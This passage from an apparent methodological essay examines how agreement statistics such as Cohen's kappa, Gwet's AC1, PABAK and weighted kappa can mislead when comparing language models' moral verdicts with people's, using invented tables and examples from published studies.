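The constant judge makes more mistakes than the majority vote, but its lower chance term almost offsets them. Gwet assumes that raters who use both verdicts evenly are probably guessing. The estimated share of posts involving a guess is therefore 61% for the majority vote of five models but only 33% for the constant judge, even though the constant judge never looks at a post.

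A slightly stronger skew would reverse the order of the AC1 scores. If people blamed 17% of posters, the constant judge would have an AC1 of 0.799 and the majority vote 0.796, even though the vote would still match people on more posts (86% against 83%). AC1 is meant to correct raw agreement, but it does worse than raw agreement on this comparison.

Vach and Gerke (2023) explain in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* why, at a fixed level of raw agreement, more skewed verdicts lower kappa and raise AC1. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which rises with skew. AC1 instead subtracts the probability that two unrelated raters with the same verdict rates would disagree, 2p(1 − p), which falls with skew. Vach and Gerke also show that AC1 need not be 0 when the raters are unrelated and can come close to 1 if both use one verdict nearly all the time.

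AC1 can be high even when raters agree as little as their verdict rates allow. In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each put 10% of cases in the rare category, but never the same case. They agree on 80% of cases, the minimum possible at those rates, and AC1 is 0.76 while kappa is −0.11. Gwet's pair 2, from the earlier table of paradoxes, also agreed on 80% of cases, including ten that both raters put in the rare category. Yet their AC1 is 0.71, lower than that of the pair who never agreed on a rare case.

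Neither AC1 nor PABAK removes the effect of prevalence. If the majority vote's hit rates stayed the same while the share of posters whom people blame fell from 50% to 2%, kappa would fall from 0.54 to 0.17, but AC1 would rise from 0.55 to 0.88 and PABAK from 0.54 to 0.79.

The name PABAK, short for "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa", is especially misleading here. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* illustrates the prevalence adjustment with two examiners who rated 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on "yes" for 52 eyes and "no" for one, and disagreed on seven, which gave a kappa of 0.18. The paper then splits the 53 agreements almost evenly, into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", and kappa rises to 0.77, about the same as PABAK.

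That exercise assumes 25 shared "no" ratings, but the examiners shared only one. A balanced sample of eyes would probably look different. A kappa of 0.18 implies that one examiner said "no" seven times and the other twice. If their hit rates stayed the same on an even mix, kappa would be 0.12 with one examiner as the reference and 0.40 with the other. These estimates are rough because they rest on so few "no" ratings, but neither is near 0.77. PABAK describes a balanced sample only if raters would make no more mistakes when the rare cases were common.

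### When AC1 answers the right question

A defender of AC1 can reply that the constant-judge test is unfair because AC1 measures something different from kappa. Wongpakaran and colleagues define AC1 as the probability that two raters agree, given that no agreement occurs by chance. It isn't meant to show whether they pick out the same rare cases. A constant judge agrees with people on 82% of posts, so by this definition it should score well.

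This reply is fair, and concurrence is sometimes what a researcher wants to know. An editor with one annotator for 10,000 posts may ask how many labels would change if a colleague had done the work. A forum's moderators may ask how many users would receive a different verdict if a model replaced the vote. But raw agreement gives both answers directly, in units anyone can understand. AC1 improves on it only if raters guessed at random on the doubtful cases and the verdict rates can show how often they did. That might be roughly true of annotators who have to label posts too short to judge, but it is hard to believe of a language model and a Reddit vote.

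Vach and Gerke also object to how researchers label AC1 values. The labels come from a scale that Landis and Koch devised for kappa, on which the constant judge's 0.785 would be "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns that kappa and AC1 values are not comparable and that the scale is inappropriate for AC1. Vach and Gerke leave open a separate role for AC1 with its own scale, though they find its comparison with expected disagreement counterintuitive. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Vach had been defending kappa since 2005 and Gwet invented AC1, but Vach and Gerke's algebra is easy to check.

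### Checking a published AC1 or PABAK

A reader who has raw agreement and AC1 for two verdicts can work back to Scott's pi:

AC1's chance term = (raw agreement − AC1) / (1 − AC1)

pi = 1 − (1 − raw agreement) / AC1's chance term

The result is sensitive to rounding when agreement is high, but it can still change how readers interpret a paper. For *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating things in videos, a second annotator repeated the quality-control decisions, most of which were "acceptable". The paper reports an overall AC1 of 0.879, calls the agreement "substantial to near-perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale, and concludes that the decisions are highly reliable.

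All the paper's AC1 values fit a sample of 100 decisions in each of five domains, although its overall raw agreement of 91% does not, since the domains average 89.6%. If that was the sample size, the original decision or the second annotator rejected 63 items, but both rejected only 11 of them. By chance, both would have rejected about three at most, so there was some real agreement, but pi is only 0.24. AC1 was highest for the sports videos, at 0.947, even though the two sides did not agree on a single rejection there.

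The constant judge is also a useful check on human-model comparisons. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that three experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of labels, with a kappa of 0.067, and recommends PABAK because nearly all the labels were "correct". A language-model pipeline agreed with the experts on 95.7%, which the paper presents as evidence that the pipeline performs within the range of human experts. If the kappa and the 92.6% come from the same pooled labels, the experts marked only about 4% of items as incorrect, so a constant judge that called everything correct would match them on about 96%.

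Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, use AC1 to measure agreement between models and people on whether documents are relevant to a search. They note that AC1's baseline is disagreement instead of chance agreement, and consider this an advantage because AC1 doesn't fall to zero on skewed clusters of documents. People marked 27% of documents as relevant in one of their two datasets and 15% in the other. A judge that marked every document irrelevant would have an AC1 of 0.65 on the first and 0.83 on the second, so a model's AC1 should be compared with those values.

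### Agreement on each verdict

de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, think that both sides of the dispute are looking for the wrong thing. They distinguish absolute measures from relative ones. Scales that are off by half a kilogram have the same absolute error whoever stands on them, but the error matters little among adults, whose weights vary widely, and a great deal among newborns. Kappa is a relative measure of this kind, since it compares the raters' mistakes with the variety in the sample. A doctor with one patient wants to know something absolute: if I see a disease here, would a colleague see it too?

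For that question they recommend "specific agreement", which Lee Dice described in 1945 and Cicchetti and Feinstein (1990), in *High agreement but low kappa*, brought back into medicine. For the AITA verdicts it is:

agreement on YTA = 2 × both YTA / (2 × both YTA + all mismatches)

agreement on NTA = 2 × both NTA / (2 × both NTA + all mismatches)

The first value is the probability that, when one side's verdict on a post is YTA, the other side's is too, averaged over both sides' YTA verdicts.

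De Vet and colleagues construct two examples in which rheumatologists look for worsening joint damage in 46 pairs of X-rays. The doctors agree on 38 pairs in both examples, but kappa is 0.45 in the first and 0.63 in the second. In the first, worsening is common, and agreement is 89% on "progression" but only 56% on "no progression". In the second, it is less common, and the figures are 77% and 86%. Like kappa, these percentages depend on prevalence, but a doctor can see what that means for a particular diagnosis.

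Per-verdict agreement also differs among the three judges when 18% of verdicts are blame. The last two columns give the hit rates, measured against people's verdicts.

| Judge | Agreement on YTA | Agreement on NTA | Blamed posters whom the judge blames | Cleared posters whom the judge clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' majority vote | 0.61 | 0.91 | 64% | 90% |
| Constant judge (always NTA) | 0 | 0.90 | 0% | 100% |
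| Shuffled judge | 0.19 | 0.81 | 20% | 80% |

Agreement on NTA is nearly useless here because the constant judge does almost as well as the models. Agreement on YTA clearly distinguishes the models from the constant judge, but it isn't corrected for chance, so 0.61 should be compared with the shuffled judge's 0.19, not zero.

Specific agreement adds the two kinds of mismatch together, so it can't show which kind is more common. In Li and colleagues' original 813 posts, there were 155 lenient mismatches and 38 harsh ones. Specific agreement is 0.74 for YTA and 0.78 for NTA, which suggests that the models handled both verdicts about equally well, and swapping the two mismatch counts would change neither value. The hit rates, 64% for YTA and 90% for NTA, do show the leniency.

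The models' overall rate of blame would hide it too on the forum's natural mix. Out of 1,000 posts, people would blame 180 posters and the models' majority vote would blame 197, which makes the vote look slightly harsh. The vote would clear 65 of the 180 posters whom people blamed, but this would be more than offset by the 82 it would blame among the 820 whom people cleared. Whether such a model is lenient depends on which posters are considered, so a paper should report both hit rates instead of calling the model "lenient".

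Machine-learning papers already report specific agreement under another name, because specific agreement on YTA is the F1 score for YTA. Two models can have similar F1 scores even when one misses many more cases than the other, so *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* reports a separate figure for the relevant studies that each model wrongly excluded. For example, in Cheng and colleagues' evenly split sample, F1 for YTA was 0.69 for GPT-4o's free replies and 0.72 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but GPT-4o missed 36% of the posters whom people blamed and Gemini missed 18%.

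### PABAK in studies of moral text

Studies of moral language often use PABAK to report how well human annotators agree before testing a model. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, do so for collections of tweets, Reddit comments and news extracts. Annotators marked which of the five values in Moral Foundations Theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) each text expressed. Trained annotators labelled the tweets and Reddit comments, and 654 crowd workers labelled the news extracts.

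| Value expressed | Reddit comments | Tweets | News extracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Loyalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Care | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Any of the five | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

Each entry is raw agreement on a rescaled range, so 0.83 means that annotators agreed on 91.5% of labels. In the Reddit comments, PABAK is higher for sanctity than for care, although annotators appear to have missed sanctity more often. Skorski and Landowska estimated the true labels with a statistical model that allows for each annotator's errors. Against those labels, the average annotator missed 55% of the comments that expressed sanctity and 42% of those that expressed care. PABAK is probably higher for sanctity because sanctity was rarer and annotators could agree by leaving it unmarked. If annotators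 made independent errors at the average rates, kappa would be roughly 0.1 for sanctity and 0.3 for care.

The 1.00 in the last row comes from what is in effect a constant judge. The news data contain only positive labels, so every annotation expresses at least one value and annotators cannot disagree about whether any is present. Skorski and Landowska warn that this combined category is unreliable in the news data.

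They score the models by false negative rate, false positive rate and balanced accuracy, rather than PABAK. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on values that are present and the accuracy on values that are absent, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%, whatever the mix of verdicts. Across the three collections, the models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) missed 19.4% of the values present on average, compared with 52.7% for human annotators, and wrongly marked 16.1% of absent ones, compared with 10.1%. A PABAK for each model would have combined these opposite differences into one number.

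### Which number for which purpose

The four cells of the two-by-two table are the most useful thing to publish, since every measure above can be calculated from them. The choice of summary figure should depend on the purpose of the comparison and is best made before seeing the results. AC1 is nearly always higher than kappa when raters have similar verdict rates, so switching to it after a disappointing kappa will almost always make the agreement look better.

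| Purpose | What to report | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how often a model would return the same verdict as people | Raw agreement | The constant judge's raw agreement on the same cases |
| Test whether a model and people single out the same cases | Kappa, or nominal alpha for several raters | How many rare verdicts the two sides shared |
| Decide whether to trust a model when it blames someone | The share of its YTA verdicts that people share | Whether the sample has the same mix as the cases the model will face |
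| Find out whether a model is lenient or harsh | Both hit rates and both sides' rates of blame | The two kinds of mismatch, counted separately |
| Compare models tested on different mixes of verdicts | Hit rates or balanced accuracy | Whether the cases were similarly difficult |
| Check annotators before using their labels as the human reference | Specific agreement on the rare label | The value that shuffled labels would give |
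| Compare with an earlier paper that used AC1 or PABAK | The same coefficient, with kappa beside it | The constant judge's score on that coefficient |

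## Cutting graded ratings and many-way verdicts into two categories

Many researchers ask people to rate how wrong an act was on a scale of five or more points, or keep all five AITA verdicts. They then dichotomize the answers, reducing them to "wrong" and "not wrong", before counting matches. The measured agreement depends heavily on where they cut the scale. Different cuts of one set of ratings can give kappas as far apart as 0.54 and 0.82.

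### Why researchers cut scales

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations of moral competence mostly test whether a model can match human judgments. A match is easy to define with two verdicts but harder to define on a five-point scale. If people answered 5, a model that answers 4 has nearly matched them, but raw agreement scores it the same as an answer of 1. Cutting the scale into two categories removes many of these near misses. It also makes the results comparable with yes-or-no verdicts and suits uses where a model must choose between two actions, such as warning a user or staying silent.

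People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 3 may express the same opinion as another's 4. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), four computer science students rated 20 scenarios on a five-point scale. Pairs of students gave the same rating 21% of the time and came within one point of each other 60% of the time, which the paper calls moderate agreement. But two raters picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would match 20% of the time and come within one point 52% of the time. The students' ratings are therefore a very weak reference, and it means little that none of the study's eleven models differed significantly from them on this scale.

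Cutting a scale into two categories discards information. Ratings of 4 and 5 may become the same verdict, while two neighboring ratings on either side of the cut become as different as 1 and 5. By choosing where to cut, the researcher also partly decides how skewed the verdicts will be.

When several people rate each case, the verdict can also depend on whether the researcher cuts each rating into two categories before combining them or averages the ratings first. Suppose five people rate an act 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, and ratings of 4 or 5 count as wrong. If the researcher cuts each rating and takes a majority vote, the act counts as wrong, by three votes to two. If the researcher averages first, the result is 2.8, which is below 4, so the act counts as not wrong.

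### One hundred cases at four cuts

Suppose people and a model rate 100 invented cases from 1 (fine) to 5 (very wrong).

| | Model: 1 | Model: 2 | Model: 3 | Model: 4 | Model: 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| People: 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| People: 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| People: 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 16 | 30 |
| People: 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 26 | 30 |
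| Total | 12 | 10 | 8 | 26 | 44 | 100 |

The model matches the human rating in 54 cases, misses it by one point in 44 and by two points in the other two. The model looks fairly good, but ordinary kappa is only 0.39 because it treats all 46 mismatches alike.

A five-point scale has four possible cuts. Each row of the next table counts a different set of ratings as "wrong".

| Ratings counted as "wrong" | People call wrong | Model calls wrong | Only the model says wrong | Only people say wrong | Raw agreement | Constant judge | Kappa |
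|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and above | 90 | 88 | 2 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 3 and above | 80 | 78 | 2 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 4 and above | 60 | 70 | 12 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 5 only | 30 | 44 | 18 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The first two cuts produce the same number of mismatches of each kind, but people call 90 cases wrong at the first cut and 80 at the second. This difference in prevalence alone raises kappa from 0.69 to 0.82, because unrelated verdicts would disagree more often at the second cut, where "wrong" is less dominant.

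The third cut gives almost the same kappa as the first (0.696 and 0.694), but for a different reason. Prevalence is much more balanced at the third cut, so skew barely lowers kappa. The model makes more mistakes there, because people rated 20 cases 3 and the model gave 12 of them a 4 or 5.

The choice of cut determines whether the model looks more lenient or harsher than people. At the first two cuts, it rates slightly fewer cases as wrong than people do. At the last, it rates 44 cases as wrong, while people rate only 30 that way. Both descriptions are accurate because the model uses the ends of the scale more than people do, giving more 1s and many more 5s. A study that reported only one cut would show one side of this pattern.

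### Leaving out the middle cases

Some researchers drop the cases rated 3 rather than decide which category to put them in. If 4 and 5 count as wrong, dropping the 20 cases that people rated 3 removes 12 of the model's 14 mismatches at that cut, leaving two among 80 cases. Raw agreement rises from 0.86 to 0.975 and kappa from 0.70 to 0.94, even though the model hasn't changed.

AITA studies do something similar when they leave out contested posts, as Li and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues did. This is reasonable, because a verdict that half the commenters rejected is a poor standard for judging a model. But the resulting kappa measures agreement only on clear cases, and a forum that used the model on all its posts would also need verdicts on the contested ones.

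Removing cases by the model's rating would be harder to defend. A researcher who dropped the eight cases that the model rated 3 would be excluding cases that were difficult for the model, and would need to report how many were excluded.

### Weighted kappa keeps the order

Jacob Cohen proposed a version of kappa in 1968 that counts large disagreements more than small ones. It compares the average distance between the two ratings of a case with the average distance expected if the ratings were unrelated:

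weighted kappa = 1 − (observed distance / expected distance)

The distance is the number of points between the ratings with linear weights, and the square of that number with quadratic weights. The formula resembles Krippendorff's alpha with an interval distance, but the expected distance is based on each rater's own rates, as in ordinary kappa.

In the invented table, 44 cases have a distance of 1 and two have a distance of 2, so the average is 0.48. Shuffling the model's ratings among the cases would give an average distance of 1.464. Linear-weighted kappa is therefore:

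1 − 0.48/1.464 = 0.67

With quadratic weights, the observed average is 0.52 and the expected one 3.64:

1 − 0.52/3.64 = 0.86

Linear-weighted kappa is the average of the kappas from the four cuts, with each kappa weighted by 1 minus that cut's chance agreement. Vanbelle and Albert (2009), in *A note on the linearly weighted kappa coefficient for ordinal scales*, proved the underlying result. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, gave a shorter proof and stated this consequence explicitly.

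| Ratings counted as "wrong" | Chance agreement | Weight | Kappa | Weight × kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and above | 0.804 | 0.196 | 0.694 | 0.136 |
| 3 and above | 0.668 | 0.332 | 0.819 | 0.272 |
| 4 and above | 0.540 | 0.460 | 0.696 | 0.320 |
| 5 only | 0.524 | 0.476 | 0.538 | 0.256 |
| Total | | 1.464 | | 0.984 |

Dividing 0.984 by 1.464 gives 0.67, the same as before.

This works because each point of difference between two ratings adds one mismatch across the four cuts. If people rated a case 3 and the model rated it 5, the case is a mismatch at the cut between 3 and 4 and at the cut between 4 and 5. In the invented table, the cuts have 6, 6, 14 and 22 mismatches, which add up to 48, the same as the total distance between the ratings. The same reasoning applies to the distances expected by chance.

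Warrens illustrates the result with two pathologists who placed 118 tissue slides in five ordered categories, from negative to invasive cancer. The four cuts give kappas of 0.78, 0.66, 0.46 and 0.66, and linear-weighted kappa is 0.65. The last cut, which separates invasive cancer from everything else, has a weight of only 0.07 in the average, compared with 0.48 for the second cut. Its weight is low because the pathologists seldom used that category, so their verdicts would have matched on 93% of slides by chance.

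Linear-weighted kappa is an average of the kappas from the individual cuts, so at least one cut always has a kappa at least as high. A researcher who tried every cut and published only the highest kappa would report 0.82 for the invented model instead of 0.67, without making any arithmetic error.

### Linear or quadratic weights

Quadratic weights are popular, and Warrens notes that they are justified in theory because the result can be interpreted as an intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from the cases instead of the raters. But they can make agreement look very high. The invented model's quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.86 is higher than its kappa at any of the four cuts, so quadratic-weighted kappa can't be an average of those kappas.

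The difference comes from small mismatches. A one-point mismatch has a distance of 1 whether or not it is squared, so squaring hardly raises the observed distance when most mismatches are small. But it greatly raises the distance expected by chance, which includes mismatches of three and four points. If no observed mismatch exceeds one point, quadratic weights cannot give a lower kappa than linear ones.

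*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) shows how much weighted kappa and exact agreement can differ. Two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, scored 3,726 pieces of moral reasoning about everyday dilemmas. Three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, had written the pieces.

| What the judges scored | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people or groups affected | 0.72 | 55.7% |
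| Longest chain of cause and effect | 0.39 | 34.6% |
| Degree of uncertainty | 0.57 | 41.2% |
| Whether the text commits to an action | not given | 89.1% |

The judges gave different answers on the number of people affected almost half the time, but the high kappa suggests that most of those answers were close to each other relative to the range of counts. That may be good enough for comparing long lists of affected people with short ones, but not for finding the exact count. The last row gives neither a kappa nor the judges' rates of "yes", so its 89.1% might be no better than the result for a judge who always gave the same answer.

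Ordered coefficients don't always differ so much from unordered ones. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) compared models' ratings of text with people's, though the ratings were not moral judgments. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.35 and 0.42 with the nominal distance and between 0.49 and 0.60 with the ordinal one. The models were evidently somewhat better at getting close to people's ratings than at matching them exactly.

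Researchers should therefore calculate weighted kappa before trying to explain a low unweighted kappa on a graded scale. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), two human annotators judged models' refusals on four criteria. Their kappas were 0.85 and 0.89 on the two yes-or-no criteria (whether the reply refused and whether it pointed to outside help), but 0.20 and 0.29 on the two rated from 1 to 5 (psychological grounding and relevance). *PsychoSafe* says a similar gap in agreement between models and humans is partly to be expected, because kappa counts near misses as heavily as large errors. That explanation is reasonable, and weighted kappa would test it. If weighted kappa were also low, the annotators would have had different ideas of what counts as psychologically grounded, which is plausible because grounding is vaguer than refusal.

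The model judge also rated psychological grounding consistently higher than both annotators did, by an average of 0.56 points over one and 0.94 over the other. Cutting the ratings into two categories would show this difference only for replies where the judge's and annotator's ratings fell on opposite sides of the cutoff.

### Average distance without a chance correction

Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, reject accuracy for ordered answers because it treats every wrong option as equally wrong. They gave eleven models 400 social rules of thumb and asked what share of people would agree with each, offering five options from under 1% to over 90%. Fifty people had already answered the same question about each rule. The score is the average number of steps between the model's answer and the most common human answer, so lower is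 better.

On rules drawn from AITA, GPT-3.5 Turbo was 1.66 steps away from people and Llama 3.1 405B was 0.54. When the prompt set out the options in a table with descriptions, the distances fell to 0.56 and 0.49, so most of the apparent difference between the two models depended on how the prompt presented the scale. Many of the other models also moved closer to people, but Llama 3.1 8B moved further away.

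The score is easy to understand, and linear-weighted kappa uses the same observed distance. But it doesn't correct for chance, so it needs a baseline. In the invented table of 100 cases, the model's average distance is 0.48, while a constant judge that rated everything 4 would average 1.00. A constant judge could do much better if people's ratings were more tightly bunched, so a distance of 0.54 is impressive only if the constant judge's distance is clearly larger.

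### Correlation can be high when agreement is not

Many studies avoid cutting ratings into categories by correlating people's ratings with the model's. A correlation measures how closely the two sets of ratings follow a straight line, not whether they are the same. If people's ratings ranged from 1 to 4 and the model's were always one point higher, the correlation would be 1 even though the two never gave the same rating.

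Quadratic-weighted kappa is stricter, as its formula shows when written in terms of averages and variances:

quadratic-weighted kappa = 2 × covariance / (people's variance + model's variance + squared difference in means)

Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and it ignores differences in mean and spread. In the invented table, the covariance is 1.56, the variances are 1.64 for people and 1.96 for the model, and the means are 3.6 and 3.8. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 3.12/3.64, or 0.86, and the correlation is 0.87. The two are close because the means and spreads are similar.

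A second invented model shows what a correlation can miss. It rates the same 100 cases, giving a 5 to every case that people rated 4 or 5 and a 1 to the rest.

| Measure | First model | All-or-nothing model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Exact agreement | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Linear-weighted kappa | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Kappa, 2 and above wrong | 0.69 | 0.29 |
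| Kappa, 3 and above wrong | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Kappa, 4 and above wrong | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Kappa, 5 only wrong | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The two correlations are almost equal, even though the second model gives the same rating to trivial and serious faults on the same side of its single dividing line. A researcher who happened to cut at 4 would find that the second model agreed perfectly with people and rank it above the first. Every other cut ranks the first model higher.

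### GPT's moral ratings

The best-known correlation in this field is 0.95, which Danica Dillion and colleagues found in 2023 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and human ratings from earlier psychological studies. Researchers took the result as a sign that language models might replace human participants in some studies, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025).

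If two sets of ratings with a correlation of 0.95 followed a joint bell curve and a researcher cut each at its median, they would match on about 90% of scenarios, not 95%, and kappa would be about 0.80. Moral ratings often bunch at the ends of the scale, so the real figures could be quite different.

Schröder and colleagues put 30 of these scenarios into a common format and collected new ratings from people and several models. The table gives the average ratings from people and GPT-4o mini for the first nine scenarios in their list, on a scale from −4 (immoral) to 4 (moral).

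| Scenario | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Pays off debts before buying things for themselves | 2.56 | 3.70 |
| Keeps his wife from leaving home | −3.00 | −3.98 |
| Breaks a wounded fighter's hand to get information | −2.30 | −3.94 |
| Looks after a sick sister's children for a year | 3.40 | 3.89 |
| Closes the elevator on an elderly neighbor | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Copies a classmate's exam answers | −2.24 | −3.80 |
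| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Turns down a well-paid job at a weapons company | 2.40 | 3.86 |
| Drives an hour out of the way to help a friend | 3.14 | 3.78 |

The correlation across these nine scenarios is 0.99. Yet GPT-4o mini's average is more extreme than people's every time, by 1.1 points on average.

The correlation of 0.99 comes almost entirely from telling good acts from bad ones. Among the five bad acts it is 0.48, and among the four good ones it is 0.37. We can't conclude much about the model from so few scenarios, but these figures show that a near-perfect overall correlation can coexist with a much weaker match on how bad the bad acts are. Cutting the scale at zero would give nine matches out of nine, which conveys almost as much as the correlation does. Quadratic-weighted kappa would not help much either. Its formula gives 0.94 for these averages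 because the gap between good and bad acts is so large that a one-point exaggeration hardly counts.

The 464 scenarios in the original comparison also mixed moral and immoral acts, so its correlation of 0.95 may have depended partly on the same contrast. Calculating the correlation separately within each group would show how much it did.

Schröder and colleagues then changed a few words in each scenario to alter its meaning. The husband, for example, now kept his wife from leaving Earth or meeting aliens. People's average rating rose from −3.00 to −0.06, but GPT-4o mini's rose only from −3.98 to −3.67. In another scenario, someone now cut off the elder's beard to shave him instead of to shame him. People's average rating was 0.48, and the model's was −3.82.

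A cut at zero would count the alien scenario as a match, because both averages are negative, even though they are 3.6 points apart. It would count the shaving scenario, where the gap is 4.3 points, as a mismatch. People's average rating in each scenario is close to zero, and their individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations above 2, so a slightly different group of participants could have reversed either outcome.

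### High correlations and clear gaps

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in a larger comparison, published in *Scientific Reports*. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), they compared average ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations from 940 people with predictions from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. The predictions correlated highly with people's ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

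The models' ratings can correlate highly with people's and still often differ from them, because stretching the scale leaves the order of the situations largely intact. The effect on a two-way verdict would depend on where the scale is cut. If it were cut at the neutral point, a bad act that the models rated too harshly would stay on the same side, but a neutral act that they rated too kindly might cross over. A cut between "bad" and "very bad" would probably turn many of the exaggerated ratings into mismatches.

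One of the models used only nine different scores across the 60 situations and the other used 16, whereas the human averages had 57 different values. The models therefore gave identical scores to situations that people saw as quite different. Some of this contrast may come from averaging, because an average over hundreds of people can take almost any value even if each person answers in whole numbers. A fairer comparison would compare a model's single answers with one person's, or average many answers from the model.

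*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the second approach to a set of short descriptions of wrongdoing, which models rated from 0 to 4. Where possible, it averages a model's top three answers, weighted by their probabilities. For other models, it averages ten separate replies. These averages can fall between whole numbers and preserve some of the model's uncertainty, and cutting them into two categories would discard that information.

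### Merging the five AITA verdicts

The AITA verdicts have no single order, so they can't be split at a cutoff the way a rating scale can. Leaving out INFO, the other four can be divided into two pairs in three ways. The first puts YTA with ESH, because the poster is at fault in both. The second puts NTA with ESH, because the other party is at fault in both. The third puts YTA with NTA, because exactly one side is at fault in each.

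Merging verdicts can't lower raw agreement, because verdicts that matched still match, but it can lower kappa. Suppose a person and a model judge 100 posts. They agree on 20 ESH and 20 NAH posts. On the other 60 they both answer YTA or NTA, but their choices are unrelated, with 15 posts for each combination. Kappa for the four verdicts is 0.59. Merging by whether the poster is at fault (YTA with ESH, NTA with NAH) keeps all 30 mismatches and lowers kappa to 0.40. Merging by whether the other party is at fault (NTA with ESH, YTA with NAH) has the same effect. Merging by whether exactly one side is at fault (YTA with NTA, ESH with NAH) removes every mismatch and raises kappa to 1.

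These numbers are related in the same way as those from cutting a graded scale. The average of the merged kappas, each weighted by 1 minus its chance agreement, is 0.59, the kappa for all four verdicts. Ordinary kappa always has this property, and *Cohen's kappa is a weighted average* (Warrens, 2011) discusses it. Unless all three merged kappas are equal, at least one is therefore higher than the four-verdict kappa and at least one is lower.

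In a study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, using five verdicts rather than two made a large difference. Models gave free-form advice on AITA dilemmas, and the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to label each reply with one of five verdicts, including "No Verdict". They checked its labels against those of two people.

| Comparison | Kappa, five verdicts | Raw agreement, five verdicts | Kappa, two verdicts |
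|---|---|---|---|
| Person with person, main text | 0.57 | 66.1% | 0.76 |
| Person with person, appendix (59 replies) | 0.59 | 67.8% | not given |
| GPT-4.1 mini with each person, appendix (59 replies) | 0.36 and 0.47 | 47.5% and 55.9% | 0.79 to 0.90 |

The main text describes a sample of 100 replies, but 66.1% and the two-verdict raw agreement of 88.7% can't be percentages of 100 whole replies. They fit 41 and 55 out of 62. The appendix uses the 59 replies left after removing duplicates. It also gives the five-verdict kappas for GPT-4.1 mini as 0.35 to 0.45 in one place, so its two-verdict range may come from a slightly different set of replies. With so few replies, the difference between 0.76 and 0.79 is not evidence that the model labels better than a person.

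GPT-4.1 mini agreed with each person much less than the two people agreed with each other when there were five verdicts, but about as well when there were two. This seems to be mainly because the model used "No Verdict" for 40% of replies, whereas people used it for 15% to 19%. The two-way version records only whether a reply implicates the narrator, so "No Verdict" presumably counts as not implicating the narrator, as NTA and NAH do. Confusing it with either of those then does not count as a disagreement. The two people disagreed mostly between ESH and YTA or between NAH and INFO, and the merge removes those disagreements too.

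The relevant figure depends on the claim the labels must support. The two-verdict kappa supports claims about how often free advice blames the narrator, but not about how often models refuse to take sides, because GPT-4.1 mini probably counted too many replies as having no verdict.

Merging verdicts into two categories also makes models look more stable. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the instruction to judge, 1,642 verdicts changed, but only 875 of them switched between blaming and clearing the narrator, so merging would nearly halve the count. It would also make the direction of change easier to see, since 775 of the 875 went from blaming the narrator to clearing them.

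A researcher can keep all the parts of an answer instead of reducing it to one category. Machidon and colleagues let annotators choose more than one reason for a judgment and measured agreement by Jaccard overlap, the number of reasons that two annotators share divided by the number that either chose. An AITA verdict could similarly be treated as a set of people to blame. YTA and ESH would have an overlap of one half, because both blame the poster but only ESH also blames the other party. YTA and NTA would have an overlap of zero. NAH would need its own rule, because two NAH verdicts blame nobody and their overlap would be zero divided by zero.

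### Choosing and reporting a cut

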